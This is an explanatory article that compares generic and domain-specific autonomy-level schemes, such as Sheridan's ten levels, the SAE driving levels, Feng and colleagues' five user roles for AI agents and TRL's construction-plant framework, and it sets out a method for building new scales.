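# Generic or Domain-Specific Autonomy Levels for AI Systems: Choosing a Starting Point and Checking What It Leaves Behind

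## What autonomy levels are and the four ways to start a scheme

An autonomy-level scheme is an ordered set of grades for how much of a task a system does without a person. At the lowest grade a person does all the work, at the highest the system does, and at the grades between they share it. The best-known example is the six-level driving scale in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard usually called J3016. On that scale, cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead is Level 1, and a robotaxi that works only within one part of a city is Level 4. Researchers have written similar scales for medical robots, virtual assistants, legal software and AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser).

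Generic, or domain-neutral, scales use wording that could fit any field, such as "the computer suggests one option". Domain-specific scales refer to the tasks, conditions and roles of one field, such as steering, motorways in daylight and the driver. Anyone grading a system also has to decide whether the grade applies to a whole product, one function, one task or one deployment. Otherwise, two people can disagree about the same car because one is grading the whole vehicle and the other its parking feature.

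### Who uses the levels

Autonomy levels are appealing largely because they are short. A law firm shopping for software has little way to compare one vendor's "AI-powered" product with another's. Eliot (2020), in *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning*, complained that the lack of agreed levels had let vendors make misleading and sometimes false claims. He argued that levels would let buyers know what they were getting, lawyers judge whether a tool would assist or replace them, and researchers track their field's progress.

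The SAE levels for driving show how people use a scheme once it has caught on. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) draws on a three-hour workshop with seven experts from universities, vehicle makers and public bodies, and on press coverage and owner's manuals. Car buyers hear about the levels in the news and in showrooms. Manufacturers use them in press releases and to set rough goals for a new model, but their engineers talk about particular features once development starts. Policymakers explain the technology to the public in levels but write regulations about specific functions. The owner's manuals for several Level 2 systems, including Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise, don't mention the levels. Seven people, all living in Europe, are weak evidence for general claims, but anyone can check the manuals.

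Buyers are not always well informed. Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Harms and others in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, although no car with even a Level 3 system had yet reached the European market.

Other users attach consequences to a level, so a careless choice matters more than it would in a press release. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) is written for risk officers, developers and regulators. Whoever registers an AI agent under it picks one of five autonomy levels for the agent. An agent at the top level goes straight into the high-risk tier, where the recommended controls include third-party validation.

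### Automation and autonomy

"Automated" and "autonomous" overlap in ordinary use, and specialists disagree on where to separate them. Eliot borrows a definition from Galdon and colleagues, who studied virtual assistants. They call a system automated if it performs a limited set of pre-programmed tasks under supervision, and autonomous if it carries out a user's goals without supervision and can learn and change over time. By this definition, software that searches documents for a lawsuit would be automated. The computer scientist Joseph Sifakis, whom Eliot also quotes, has a stricter definition. He says an autonomous system must interpret its surroundings, keep an up-to-date model of them, choose among goals, plan how to reach them, and adjust its behavior as conditions change.

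SAE International avoids the word "autonomous" in J3016 for two main reasons. Many vehicles that people call autonomous may rely on outside communication for important functions, which would make "cooperative" a better description. Also, autonomy in law means self-government, but even the most advanced driving system follows its user's commands. The committee also complains that people use the word inconsistently. Some reserve it for Level 5, others apply it to every level, and some state laws use it for roughly Level 3 and above.

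A popular version of the second objection is that a truly autonomous car, told to drive to work, would go to the beach instead. Fernández Llorca (2021), in *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles*, answers that the user always chooses the destination and the levels cover only how the vehicle gets there, so a car could be autonomous in its driving without choosing where it goes. He also doesn't think a radio link makes a car less autonomous, since it makes no difference whether the car detects the state of a traffic light by radio or through a camera. He would reserve the word "autonomous" for Level 5.

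His answer works for driving, where choosing a destination is easy to separate from the rest of the task. It may work less well for an AI agent, whose user might give it a vague goal and let it decide what would satisfy that goal. For most purposes, though, the choice of word matters less than what the levels grade. The SAE levels and the ten-point scale described below both grade how work is divided between a person and a machine, so calling either one "levels of automation" or "levels of autonomy" does little harm. A scheme for autonomy in Sifakis's sense would also have to grade the choice of goals and the capacity to adapt.

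### Four ways to start

Someone who needs a scheme for a new field rarely begins with a blank page. Eliot lists four strategies:

1. Apply a generic scale to the field as it is.
2. Take a generic scale, reshape it, and fit the result to the field.
3. Start afresh and write a new scale for the field.
4. Take a scale that someone made for domain X and rework it for domain Y.

The source scheme is the one a designer starts from, and the target domain is the field where people will use the finished scheme. Adapting means reshaping a generic scale, and transferring means reworking a scale from another field. Eliot, who transferred the SAE levels to legal reasoning, accepts that any of the four ways to start can in principle produce a good scheme, but he warns that the starting point can leave unwanted features that a different one would have avoided.

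Whether a scheme is adapted or transferred depends on whether its source scheme is generic, which can be hard to tell. For example, the most famous generic scale began as work on sea-floor machines.

### The ten-point scale from undersea work

Liu and colleagues trace graded levels of automation back to a ten-level scale of 1978 by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens later refined it, and their wording is the one that Eliot reproduces as an example of a generic scale. In brief:

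1. The computer offers no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterward.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
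9. It acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

Nothing in this list mentions the sea, but *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) is a 188-page review of how people control underwater vehicles from a distance, especially the vehicles' mechanical arms and sensors. A teleoperator is a machine that extends a person's reach to a remote or dangerous place. The tasks Sheridan and Verplank had in mind were searching the sea floor, recovering objects and handling equipment.

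People wanted so many intermediate grades because human divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody yet knew how to build a fully independent robot for jobs that differed each time. The practical course was to add a little computer help to a machine that a person still controlled. In an experimental system at Sheridan's laboratory, an operator could program an arm to take a nut off a bolt. The arm turned the nut and pulled. If the force on the arm showed that the nut was still attached, the arm went back and turned it again. The operator could take over at any moment by pulling the control stick.

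The standard generic scale was domain-specific at first. It became generic because its wording is about options, approvals and reports, which exist in almost any job, and because later researchers applied it well beyond work at sea. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the computer tells the person after acting, which would matter to someone supervising a distant machine through a poor connection. The ten levels don't cover the conditions in which the system works or who steps in when it fails, both of which are central to the SAE levels.

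### The SAE levels

SAE International first issued J3016 in January 2014. The standard is voluntary and imposes no requirements, but Fernández Llorca describes it as a "de facto" standard because organizations around the world have adopted it and it appears in a growing number of legal frameworks. Readers need four terms that J3016 defines to understand the levels.

The dynamic driving task is everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. It includes steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road and reacting to it, planning maneuvers, and signaling to others. It excludes deciding where to go and when to leave.

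Object and event detection and response is the part of the driving task that consists of noticing, recognizing, and responding appropriately to what is on or near the road.

Fallback is what has to happen when the system fails or leaves the conditions it can handle. A person may take over driving or bring the vehicle to a safe stop. At the higher levels, the system must be able to stop safely by itself, for example by pulling onto the shoulder, parking and calling for help.

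The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions the manufacturer designed the system for. It can cover types of road, weather, speed, time of day and geography. One of SAE's examples is a truck that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution center 30 miles away, by a fixed route and only in daytime. The first edition of J3016 used the term "driving mode" instead, but the committee later dropped it as too imprecise.

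With these terms, the whole scale fits into a small grid:

| Level | Steering and speed | Detection and response | Fallback | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Does not apply |
| 1: Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: Conditional driving automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user | Limited |
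| 4: High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

A car moves from Level 0 to Level 1 when the system continuously controls either steering or speed, but not both at once. Automatic emergency braking leaves a car at Level 0 because it acts only for a moment. Kim and colleagues put lane keeping assistance at Level 1, but SAE International explicitly excludes it as a momentary intervention and puts lane centering at Level 1 instead. Kim and colleagues describe a feature that helps keep the car in the middle of its lane, which sounds like lane centering.

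At Level 2, the system handles steering and speed together, but the driver is still supposed to give the road their full attention and correct the system's mistakes.

The person's job changes most at Level 3. The system also takes on detection and response, so it performs the entire driving task and the person may stop supervising. SAE calls this person a fallback-ready user, who must be able to take over when the system issues a takeover request. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request.

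At Level 4 the system also handles the fallback. A person in the driver's seat is a passenger and may be asleep. If the motorway ends and nobody takes the wheel, the car brings itself to a safe stop.

Level 5 removes the ODD limit without adding any new part of the driving task. The system can drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled person could, though SAE limits this to roads within the vehicle's region of the world and allows the car to wait out a white-out snowstorm.

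The first four steps move work from the person to the system, and the last widens the conditions in which the system can operate. SAE International acknowledges that roles and conditions are separate dimensions, which the committee combined for simplicity. As a result, a higher level is not always harder to achieve. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have worked at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 system for open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to engineer. A full description of a feature at Levels 1 to 4 therefore needs both its level and its ODD. Eliot considers the ODD an advance over other schemes because it lets a field recognize autonomy in one part of its work before every part is autonomous.

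SAE also states that the levels are "nominal, rather than ordinal". They name different divisions of roles, and a higher number doesn't imply a better product or more sophisticated technology. The committee also rules out fractional levels such as 2.5. Kim and colleagues found that the levels still serve as a ranking and that some suppliers advertise "Level 2+". They suggest that future schemes might do without numbers. A scale that runs from "no" to "full" automation will probably look like a ranking whatever its makers say about it.

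The scale grades a single feature while that feature is switched on, a rule that matters to anyone who wants to copy the scale. A car can have Level 1 cruise control and a Level 3 feature for traffic jams, so the car as a whole has no single level. Fernández Llorca calls the belief that levels apply to whole vehicles a common misconception.

The second rule is that manufacturers assign levels based on what they designed a feature to do. SAE International says no complete set of tests could establish a feature's level from the outside. A fallback-ready user who falls asleep at Level 3 is still the fallback-ready user, and a prototype intended for Level 4 stays at Level 4 even if a test driver supervises every trip. A level therefore describes who is supposed to do what, and isn't evidence that the feature drives well.

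SAE published the latest edition of J3016 in April 2021. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists the main changes as a clearer line between Levels 3 and 4 and new terms for remote support. The kind of remote help a car needs can decide its level. If a remote assistant looks through a stopped car's cameras and tells it that the object in its lane is an empty bag, the car can still be Level 4, because the system does all the driving. If the car needs a remote person to perform the fallback, it is Level 3.

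A successor to the current edition of the SAE levels is in preparation. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a technically equivalent text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, which the catalogue iTeh Standards lists as "to be revised". The German standards institute DIN lists a committee draft of a replacement under the same title, from a project that began in August 2023. Anyone who borrows the SAE levels now should note which edition they used.

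### One scheme for each strategy

Existing work illustrates all four of Eliot's strategies, though the example of adapting is the weakest. Liu and colleagues' risk framework uses, unchanged, a five-level scale by Feng and colleagues that grades an AI agent by the role left to its user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. Kim and colleagues report that several researchers have considered adapting Sheridan's ten levels to driving, partly to cover control shared between driver and system, but these are proposals, not an established scheme. Sheridan and Verplank's work can serve as the example of starting fresh, since the tradition begins with it. The example of transfer is Yang and colleagues' six levels for medical robots, which Eliot presents as a reuse of the SAE levels. They range from a robot that only follows its operator's commands to a "robotic surgeon"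 that performs a whole operation.

| Strategy | Scheme | Source scheme | Target domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply a generic scale as it is | Autonomy levels in the framework of Liu and colleagues | Feng and colleagues' five user roles | AI agents inside organizations |
| Adapt a generic scale | Proposals that Kim and colleagues review | Sheridan's ten levels | Driving |
| Start afresh | Ten levels of Sheridan and Verplank | None | Undersea teleoperation |
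| Transfer from domain X to domain Y | Yang and colleagues' six levels | SAE levels for driving | Medical robots |

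## Using a generic scale, unchanged or adapted

Someone who adopts a generic scale doesn't have to write any levels, but does need to check what the scale grades. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sorts recent scales for AI agents into those based on the agent's task performance, the agent's role and the user's role. The role names are easy to mix up. Morris and colleagues call an AI at Level 2 a "consultant" and one at Level 3 a "collaborator". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses the same two words in the opposite order, because its names describe the user.

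### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The user is whoever makes the original request, and could be another AI agent. Autonomy in this sense differs from capability, which is how well the agent performs, and from agency, which depends largely on the agent's tools. A program that can only do arithmetic but runs all day with nobody watching has little agency and a lot of autonomy, while an agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has a lot of agency and little autonomy. Developers can therefore choose an agent's level of autonomy, and can keep a very capable agent at a low level.

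To illustrate this, they describe one agent handling the same request at all five levels, with the same model, tools and computer each time. The user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release.

At Level 1 the user is an operator and runs the project. The agent suggests search queries when the user opens a browser, summarizes a report when the user clicks a button, and suggests code while the user charts data. It carries out a suggestion only after the user approves it.

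At Level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan. The user edits it and divides up the work, assigning the reading of reports to the agent and keeping the hypotheses and data analysis. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent tells the user, who decides to skip it. The user can take over the agent's work at any time, for example if it starts inventing references.

At Level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work, but asks the user which literature to explore further and whether its references look reliable. The user can no longer take over, but can pause the agent and request changes, such as postponing the data analysis until they have seen the research questions.

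At Level 4 the user is an approver. The agent shows its plan but doesn't ask for comments. It picks data sets by itself and contacts the user only when it needs a password, gets stuck or is about to do something consequential. Before writing the report, it proposes a casual document in bullet points and asks the user to confirm. A Level 3 agent might instead ask what the user wants from the report.

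At Level 5 the user is an observer. The agent works around any obstacles and delivers a finished report with code and figures. The user can read the activity log or shut the agent down, but can't redirect it.

Each level comes with controls that the developer must provide. The example systems are as Feng and colleagues found them in June 2025.

| Level | User's role | Required controls | Example |
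|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | User does the planning and starts or approves each action | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent can hand over control to each other and see shared progress | OpenAI Operator |
| 3 | Consultant | User can give detailed feedback, beyond a yes or no | Gemini Deep Research |
| 4 | Approver | Agent requests approval for consequential actions, under conditions the user can set | Devin |
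| 5 | Observer | User has an emergency off switch | Voyager |

The user's controls help a rater tell neighboring levels apart. If the user can take over the work directly, the agent is probably at Level 2 rather than Level 3. If the user can only stop the agent, it is at Level 5.

### Using the levels as they stand

The risk framework of Liu and colleagues uses these levels unchanged. Levels 1 and 2 count as low risk, Levels 3 and 4 as medium and Level 5 as high. The person registering an agent also scores it from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as how reversible its actions are and how sensitive its data is, and a single 3 puts the agent in the high-risk tier whatever its autonomy level. In one worked example, a decision support system at Level 1 or 2 is in the high-risk tier because some systems of that type handle regulated medical or financial data. Levels 3 and 4 affect the tier only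 when the other scores are on the border between low and medium.

So the generic scale has little influence on the result except at the top, and most of the information about a particular deployment comes from the twelve dimensions. One of these dimensions, also called autonomy, grades human supervision in three steps, so the framework in effect grades autonomy twice.

The main benefit of leaving a scale unchanged is that people can compare products that have little else in common. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five levels to 30 widely used agents, using public documents and, where possible, the products' interfaces. It placed ordinary chat assistants at Levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at Levels 4 to 5. Business platforms were at Levels 1 to 2 while a customer was designing an agent, and often at Levels 3 to 5 once the agent was running and reacting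 to events such as a new email. Levels written only for browser agents could not have been used to compare all three kinds of product.

### What a single number leaves out

The index also shows a weakness, since most of the agents span a range of levels. Staufer and colleagues put ChatGPT Agent at Levels 2 to 4. They put Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at Levels 1 to 4, because it resembles a simple chatbot in its planning mode but can take many steps on its own when the user turns on automatic approval. A buyer learns very little from a range that covers four of the five levels. The range can also matter to users, who may not realize which requests will make a chat product act on real websites.

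Grading each mode or deployment separately, as the SAE levels do with features, would remove much of the spread, but not all of it, because the parts of a single task also differ. The online reference page *Autonomy* reports Miller and Parasuraman's point that such scales work best when applied to each subtask, and that a grade for the whole task amounts to an average. Feng and colleagues' own Level 2 example fits this description, because the agent reads the reports by itself while the user does the data analysis, and neither half looks much like the "collaboration" that the level describes.

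A generic scale also leaves raters to supply the details of their field. A Level 4 agent seeks approval for consequential actions, but the level definitions don't help raters decide which actions those are. An accountant and a chemical engineer would give different answers. Feng and colleagues list this as an open question for the agent's developers too.

The user-role levels also don't account for the conditions in which a system works. Liu and colleagues give Waymo's cars as an example of a physical agent and say that such agents would be at Level 5 in the riskiest case. On the SAE scale, a robotaxi stays at Level 4 because its operational design domain (ODD) is limited.

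For coding assistants, Liu and colleagues added some of the missing detail themselves. Their framework describes four ways of deploying one: as autocomplete, as an agent that edits files with approval, as an agent that runs long workflows and may skip approvals, and as an agent with access to live systems. Choosing one of the four helps users check the autonomy level they picked, which suggests that the generic wording wasn't enough for this purpose. The choice doesn't affect the risk tier. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that different users may still score the same system differently.

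Feng and colleagues propose a test that could replace some of this judgment. An evaluator runs the agent on benchmark tasks without help and rates it Level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. Otherwise, the evaluator adds approvals, then consultation, then closer collaboration until the agent succeeds, and the amount of help determines the level. Someone still has to choose tasks and a success rate that suit the field. The test also fits poorly with the definition of autonomy as a design choice. An agent that succeeds alone but lets its user take over at any moment would be rated Level 5, although its controls belong to Level 2.

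### Adding a second scale

One response is to keep the user roles and add a second scale. Safin and Balta (2026) did this for public authorities in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*. They rewrote the examples around officials who assess permits and keep records, and added five levels of agency. These range from an agent that works only with text someone gives it to one that can take actions that are hard to undo, such as submitting a final document or making a payment.

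The pair of grades separates agents that a single grade would group together. An agent that scans new legislation and posts summaries can run with very little human involvement, even under strict rules, because it can't alter any official record. An agent that files contracts with equally little human involvement has the same autonomy level but is much harder to justify.

The adaptation also changed one of the original levels. Safin and Balta's Level 5 lets the human supervisor intervene, while Feng and colleagues' Level 5 allows only an emergency stop. An authority that compared its own Level 5 agents with those in the AI Agent Index would be comparing different things. Even a small change of wording can remove the comparability that made the generic scale attractive, and the change is especially easy to miss when the level keeps its name and number.

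*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes larger changes for use at ExxonMobil. Zheng, Dong and colleagues consider the user roles widely applicable but object that the scale has no procedure for judging what an agent can do or how much harm its mistakes could do. They use one five-level scale for an agent's capability and another for the autonomy the company allows it. The agent's capability sets an upper limit on its allowed autonomy, and reviewers choose a level at or below that limit based on the risk. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level, the developers must redesign the application.

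This procedure reintroduces domain knowledge. At the third allowed level, an agent may carry out a series of steps if a person approves them, they are reversible, or there is a way to limit the damage. Zheng and colleagues note that a coding agent's changes to a source code repository count as reversible, but commands to an industrial chemical process don't. Reviewers applying the same levels to both agents need to know the plant to recognize this difference.

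### A level for each stage of the work

Another way to adapt a generic scale is to divide the task into stages and grade each one. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, set out to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. Their model has four stages:

1. Acquiring information.
2. Analyzing it.
3. Selecting a decision or action.
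4. Carrying out the action.

Each stage can have its own level of automation, but Sheridan's ten points are mainly about the third stage, according to TRL's *Connected and Autonomous Plant Autonomous Capability Framework*, which the British transport research company wrote for construction machines. From the fifth point on, they also cover part of the fourth stage.

Suppose a contractor fits an old digger with equipment that surveys the site and displays an up-to-date map of the terrain. The operator still makes every decision and moves every lever. This digger has no obvious place on a scale that begins with options for action, but a separate level for each stage would show that the first two stages are now partly automated and the other two are still manual. Separate levels would also suit the reverse case, a machine that moves automatically but relies on a person to look where it is going.

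With this much detail, there is no longer one number to quote. In air traffic control, Save and Feuerberg, whose 2012 scheme TRL reviewed, defined six levels for each of the first two stages, seven for decisions and nine for actions, and deliberately gave systems no overall level. The European master plan for air traffic management later merged their work with the SAE levels into a single six-level summary for readers who weren't experts in automation.

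Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, also doubt the theory behind the stages. They agree with Kaber that models based on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems. This is a serious objection to using levels to predict how well people will perform with a new machine, but it matters less if the levels only record who does what.

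Several schemes in robotics fall between rating autonomy with a single number and rating it with four. In *Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2014), Beer, Fisk and Rogers considered who senses, who plans and who acts, and arranged the possibilities on a ten-point scale from manual operation to full autonomy. A designer therefore thinks about each stage but ends up with one number. The drawback is that some neighboring levels divide the three stages in the same way and differ in who takes the initiative. For farm robots, *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture* keeps the four stages but uses a ten-point scale for the last two.

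Other papers divide the grading differently. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* reviews robots one function at a time, to see which kinds of sensing and movement researchers usually automate. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting separately on the robot, the AI's advice, the workflow and the people in charge, because a single label could hide important differences among them. Many robotics researchers think one grade is too few, but they agree less on which grades should replace it.

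### The construction plant framework

TRL's framework covers construction machines such as rollers, excavators and dump trucks, which the British industry calls "plant". National Highways, which runs England's main roads, commissioned work on the wider adoption of automated plant. An early task was to define levels that manufacturers, contractors and clients could all use.

TRL began by reviewing levels from other industries, including driving, farming, rail, mining, aviation and manufacturing. The schemes differ in ways that reflect the work in each industry. The grades for metro trains don't include operating conditions, since a train can't leave its track. One maker of farm machinery treats cooperation between machines as a separate level. A scheme for factories has separate scales for physical and mental work. Two mining schemes resemble the SAE levels, but TRL found no explanation of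 how their makers developed them.

TRL preferred the four stages to the SAE structure partly because construction machines do many kinds of work, not just driving. Contractors may also fit new equipment to old machines, and separate stages let them regrade only the part that changed. The SAE levels combine noticing, interpreting and choosing into one item, which hides how a person and a machine can share them. A single SAE level can also cover very different machines, as Level 4 does with airport shuttles and robotaxis. TRL considered this loss of detail a safety problem on building sites, where people work close to machines and the work itself changes the ground.

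The finished framework renames the stages and gives each its own levels:

| Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Person | Person and machine | Machine | – | – |
| Understand | Person | Machine compares readings with set values | Machine also predicts | Machine also learns and needs no person | – |
| Decide | Person | Machine lists options; person may choose another | Person must choose from the list | Machine chooses; person can override | Machine |
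| Act | Person | Machine guides person | Machine restricts person | Machine acts; person supervises | Machine |

Nothing in this table is about construction. TRL kept the wording free of particular tasks so that people could compare different machines, such as a compactor and a bulldozer, and it first explains every level with the example of parking a car. TRL adapted the scale to construction through its choice of structure, its worked examples and a long account of site conditions.

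The levels allow 3 × 4 × 5 × 5 = 300 combinations, but many make no sense. For instance, if only the operator observes the surroundings, the machine can't offer useful options or restrict the operator's movements. TRL's general rule is that information has to reach whoever takes part in the next stage. TRL also gives a simpler version, in which a person or machine that has no part in one stage should have none in later stages. The simpler version forbids some arrangements that the general rule allows, such as a machine doing all the observing and then showing its findings to an operator who makes the decision. The general rule is the better guide for machines that people supervise from a distance.

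### A compactor and an excavator

TRL works through the example of a compactor, a roller that presses down soil or other material, which scores 1 for Observe, 2 for Understand, 3 for Decide and 3 for Act. At these levels, the compactor uses satellite positioning, radar or laser scanning, and a compaction monitor, while the operator also keeps watch. The compactor identifies which areas it has already covered and predicts what another pass would achieve. It then chooses its speed, path and settings, which the operator can override, and drives itself under the operator's supervision.

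TRL divides compaction into three subtasks: driving, adjusting the compaction settings and checking whether the job is finished. It notes that a manufacturer could automate each one independently, but its example gives the whole machine one level per stage. The averaging that Miller and Parasuraman described therefore still happens within each stage. A complete description of the compactor would need twelve levels, one for each subtask at each stage, which would be hard to fit in a sales catalogue.

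An excavator has so many uses that TRL grades it for a single task, digging soil on a slope. A person or the system has to track the slope's angle, the arm's position, the load in the bucket and the strength of the ground, or the machine may tip over. At Understand level 1, the system calculates the excavator's current stability and compares it with a threshold. At level 2, it can predict how a future movement would affect stability, and at level 3 it also learns from earlier digging.

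The Act levels show particularly well what the stages add. At level 1, an alarm sounds if the operator moves the excavator's arm beyond the safe zone. At level 2, the system prevents the movement. This difference matters considerably to a person standing next to the excavator, but both excavators would probably be at Level 0 on a scale modeled on SAE's, which doesn't count warnings or momentary interventions as driving automation.

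### What TRL borrowed from the SAE levels

The four stages describe how a machine works, but not where it can work or what happens when something goes wrong. To cover these, TRL adapted the ODD and fallback from the SAE levels.

TRL considered SAE's terms "limited" and "unlimited" too vague and asked for an explicit description of the ODD with every classification. It started from PAS 1883, a British specification that describes the operating conditions of road vehicles in terms of scenery, environmental conditions and moving elements such as traffic. This approach works on roads because they are built for vehicles. Off the road, the ground may be too steep or soft for a vehicle, and heavy rain can change it within hours. TRL's list therefore covers slopes, trenches, buried cables and dust, as well as positioning signals, communications and digital site plans.

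Construction machines may need more than one ODD. An excavator can safely drive across a slope on which digging would make it topple, so its designers have to specify the conditions for driving and digging separately. Recognizing this need took knowledge of excavators, which rewording the levels could not have supplied.

Fallback has three grades. At the lowest, a person watches the machine and takes over when necessary. At the next, the machine detects the problem and prompts a person to take over. At the highest, the machine handles the problem itself. These grades correspond closely to the driver, the fallback-ready user and the system in the SAE table. In the excavator example, heavy rain floods the site and weakens the slope. Depending on the grade, the operator has to notice the danger, the system detects it and alerts the operator, or the system either stops digging or moves to safety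 by itself.

Fallback could differ from stage to stage. To keep the scheme manageable, TRL suggests reporting the lowest fallback grade of any stage, as an indication of how much responsibility remains with people. This is safer than reporting an average, because if even one stage needs constant watching, somebody has to be there.

### What the workshop ratings show

Zenzic, a British organization concerned with self-driving vehicles, reviewed the framework during its development. TRL then presented a full draft at workshops between November 30 and December 2, 2021. The report lists attendance as 31 industry stakeholders in one passage and 35 organizations in another, while its acknowledgments name 28 organizations. Participants included machine designers and buyers, building site managers and plant operators. They rated the levels 4 out of 5 for ease of understanding and 3.9 for usefulness.

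These scores are encouraging, particularly for a scheme with four separate scales, and TRL used the participants' comments to refine the draft. But TRL doesn't report how many people gave ratings, how widely their answers varied or whether operators and manufacturers saw the levels differently. It also doesn't report ratings for an alternative, such as a single scale like SAE's, so the scores don't show that four stages were the better choice.

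The participants also rated the levels just after hearing them explained with prepared examples. Following someone else's grading of a compactor is easier than grading an unfamiliar machine, and two people who both find the levels clear may still grade the same machine differently. TRL doesn't report asking participants to grade machines independently and comparing their answers. The usefulness score reflects what participants expected, before they had used the levels to buy a machine or plan a site.

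TRL expected users to disagree about some machines at first but to reach a common view with practice. It called the framework a "public beta version" and encouraged the industry to try it and suggest changes.

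## Building a new scale for one domain

TRL adapted four generic stages to construction machines. A designer building a new scale instead studies the systems and jobs in one field first, then decides how many levels the field needs and what should separate them.

People often build new scales by intuition. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, surveyed 73 papers that proposed new taxonomies in information systems, computer science and business. They judged that 24 of the papers relied on the researchers' own sense of what was reasonable, and 30 didn't identify a method. They wrote a step-by-step method to replace this guesswork, and Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues (2021) added guidance in *An Update for Taxonomy Designers*.

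In the method, a taxonomy is a set of dimensions, each with at least two characteristics, and every object has exactly one characteristic in each dimension. The SAE scale for driving has one dimension with six characteristics, which are its levels. TRL's stages form four dimensions with three, four, five and five characteristics.

This definition doesn't order the characteristics, because the method is meant for taxonomies of every kind. Someone who uses the method for autonomy levels has to add the requirement that each level leave less for a person to do than the level below it.

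### Fixing the purpose

The method comes down to four steps:

1. Choose the meta-characteristic, the one property that every distinction in the scheme must serve.
2. Choose the conditions for stopping.
3. Work from real cases to categories, or from concepts to cases.
4. Check the result against the stopping conditions, and repeat step 3 if it fails any of them.

The meta-characteristic depends on who will use the scheme and what for. Nickerson and colleagues give the example of a taxonomy of computers, where buyers who care about processing power need distinctions in processor speed and memory, while those who care about everyday use need distinctions in the user interface and in how many programs can run at once. Without a stated purpose, a designer can collect dozens of unrelated features and hope that a pattern will emerge. Nickerson and colleagues admit that in their own work the meta-characteristic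 sometimes became clear only partway through, when they asked what their proposed distinctions had in common.

Suppose a group of clinics wants autonomy levels for AI systems that handle messages from patients. If managers will use the levels to plan staffing, the meta-characteristic could be the work that staff must still do on each message. If patients will use them to find out whether a person has read their message, the designer needs a different scale. That scale may omit a distinction that matters to managers, such as whether a nurse spends one minute or five on a reply.

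### Moving between cases and concepts

A designer who has many examples but knows little about the field should start with the examples and look for what they have in common. One who knows the field well but has few examples should start with concepts and then look for systems that fit them. A designer with plenty of both can use judgment to choose between these approaches. Nickerson and colleagues advise a designer with little of either to study the field before classifying anything.

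The clinics' designer might start with three products. One sorts messages by urgency, another drafts replies for a nurse to edit and send, and a third answers questions about appointments by itself but forwards everything else to staff. These suggest three levels: staff write the reply, the system drafts it for staff to approve, or the system sends it alone.

The scale has two problems. The third product fits both the lowest level and the highest, depending on the message, so the designer should grade each type of message rather than the whole product. The sorting product falls at the lowest level because it writes nothing, but a mistake could leave an urgent message unread until the next day, so sorting needs its own dimension.

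On the second pass, the designer could start from a concept instead. Staff may also check replies after the system has sent them, which suggests a third dimension, whether staff check every sent reply, a sample or none. The designer then looks for clinics that work in each of these ways. If every clinic checks a sample, the dimension doesn't distinguish between any systems and the designer should drop it.

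Nickerson and colleagues' demonstration, on mobile phone applications, developed similarly. Their first pass covered only voice calls, messaging and mobile TV. It produced two dimensions, one for whether the user interacts in real time and one for whether information flows in one direction or both. Since both dimensions were new and many applications remained, they made another pass with five more of them, including navigation and advertising.

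### Knowing when to stop

Besides the definition itself, Nickerson and colleagues list eight objective conditions for stopping, from which a designer can choose. Some require coverage, meaning that the designer has examined all the objects or a representative sample, and that every characteristic has at least one real object. Others require stability, meaning that the last pass didn't add, merge or split any dimensions or characteristics, or merge or split any objects. The rest rule out duplicates. For the clinics, a pass through several new products would satisfy the stability conditions if it changed nothing.

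Five further conditions require judgment. The taxonomy should be concise, distinguish the objects well enough to be interesting, cover the whole field, be easy to extend, and explain something about the objects instead of describing every detail. The first two can conflict, as they did in the choice between one number and several for TRL.

The condition that every characteristic needs a real object is awkward for autonomy levels because designers often want a top level that no system has reached yet, such as SAE International's Level 5. They can knowingly break the rule, or leave the level out and add it when a suitable system appears. Leaving it out is safer if nobody yet knows what such a system would look like, but it makes the scale less useful for planning.

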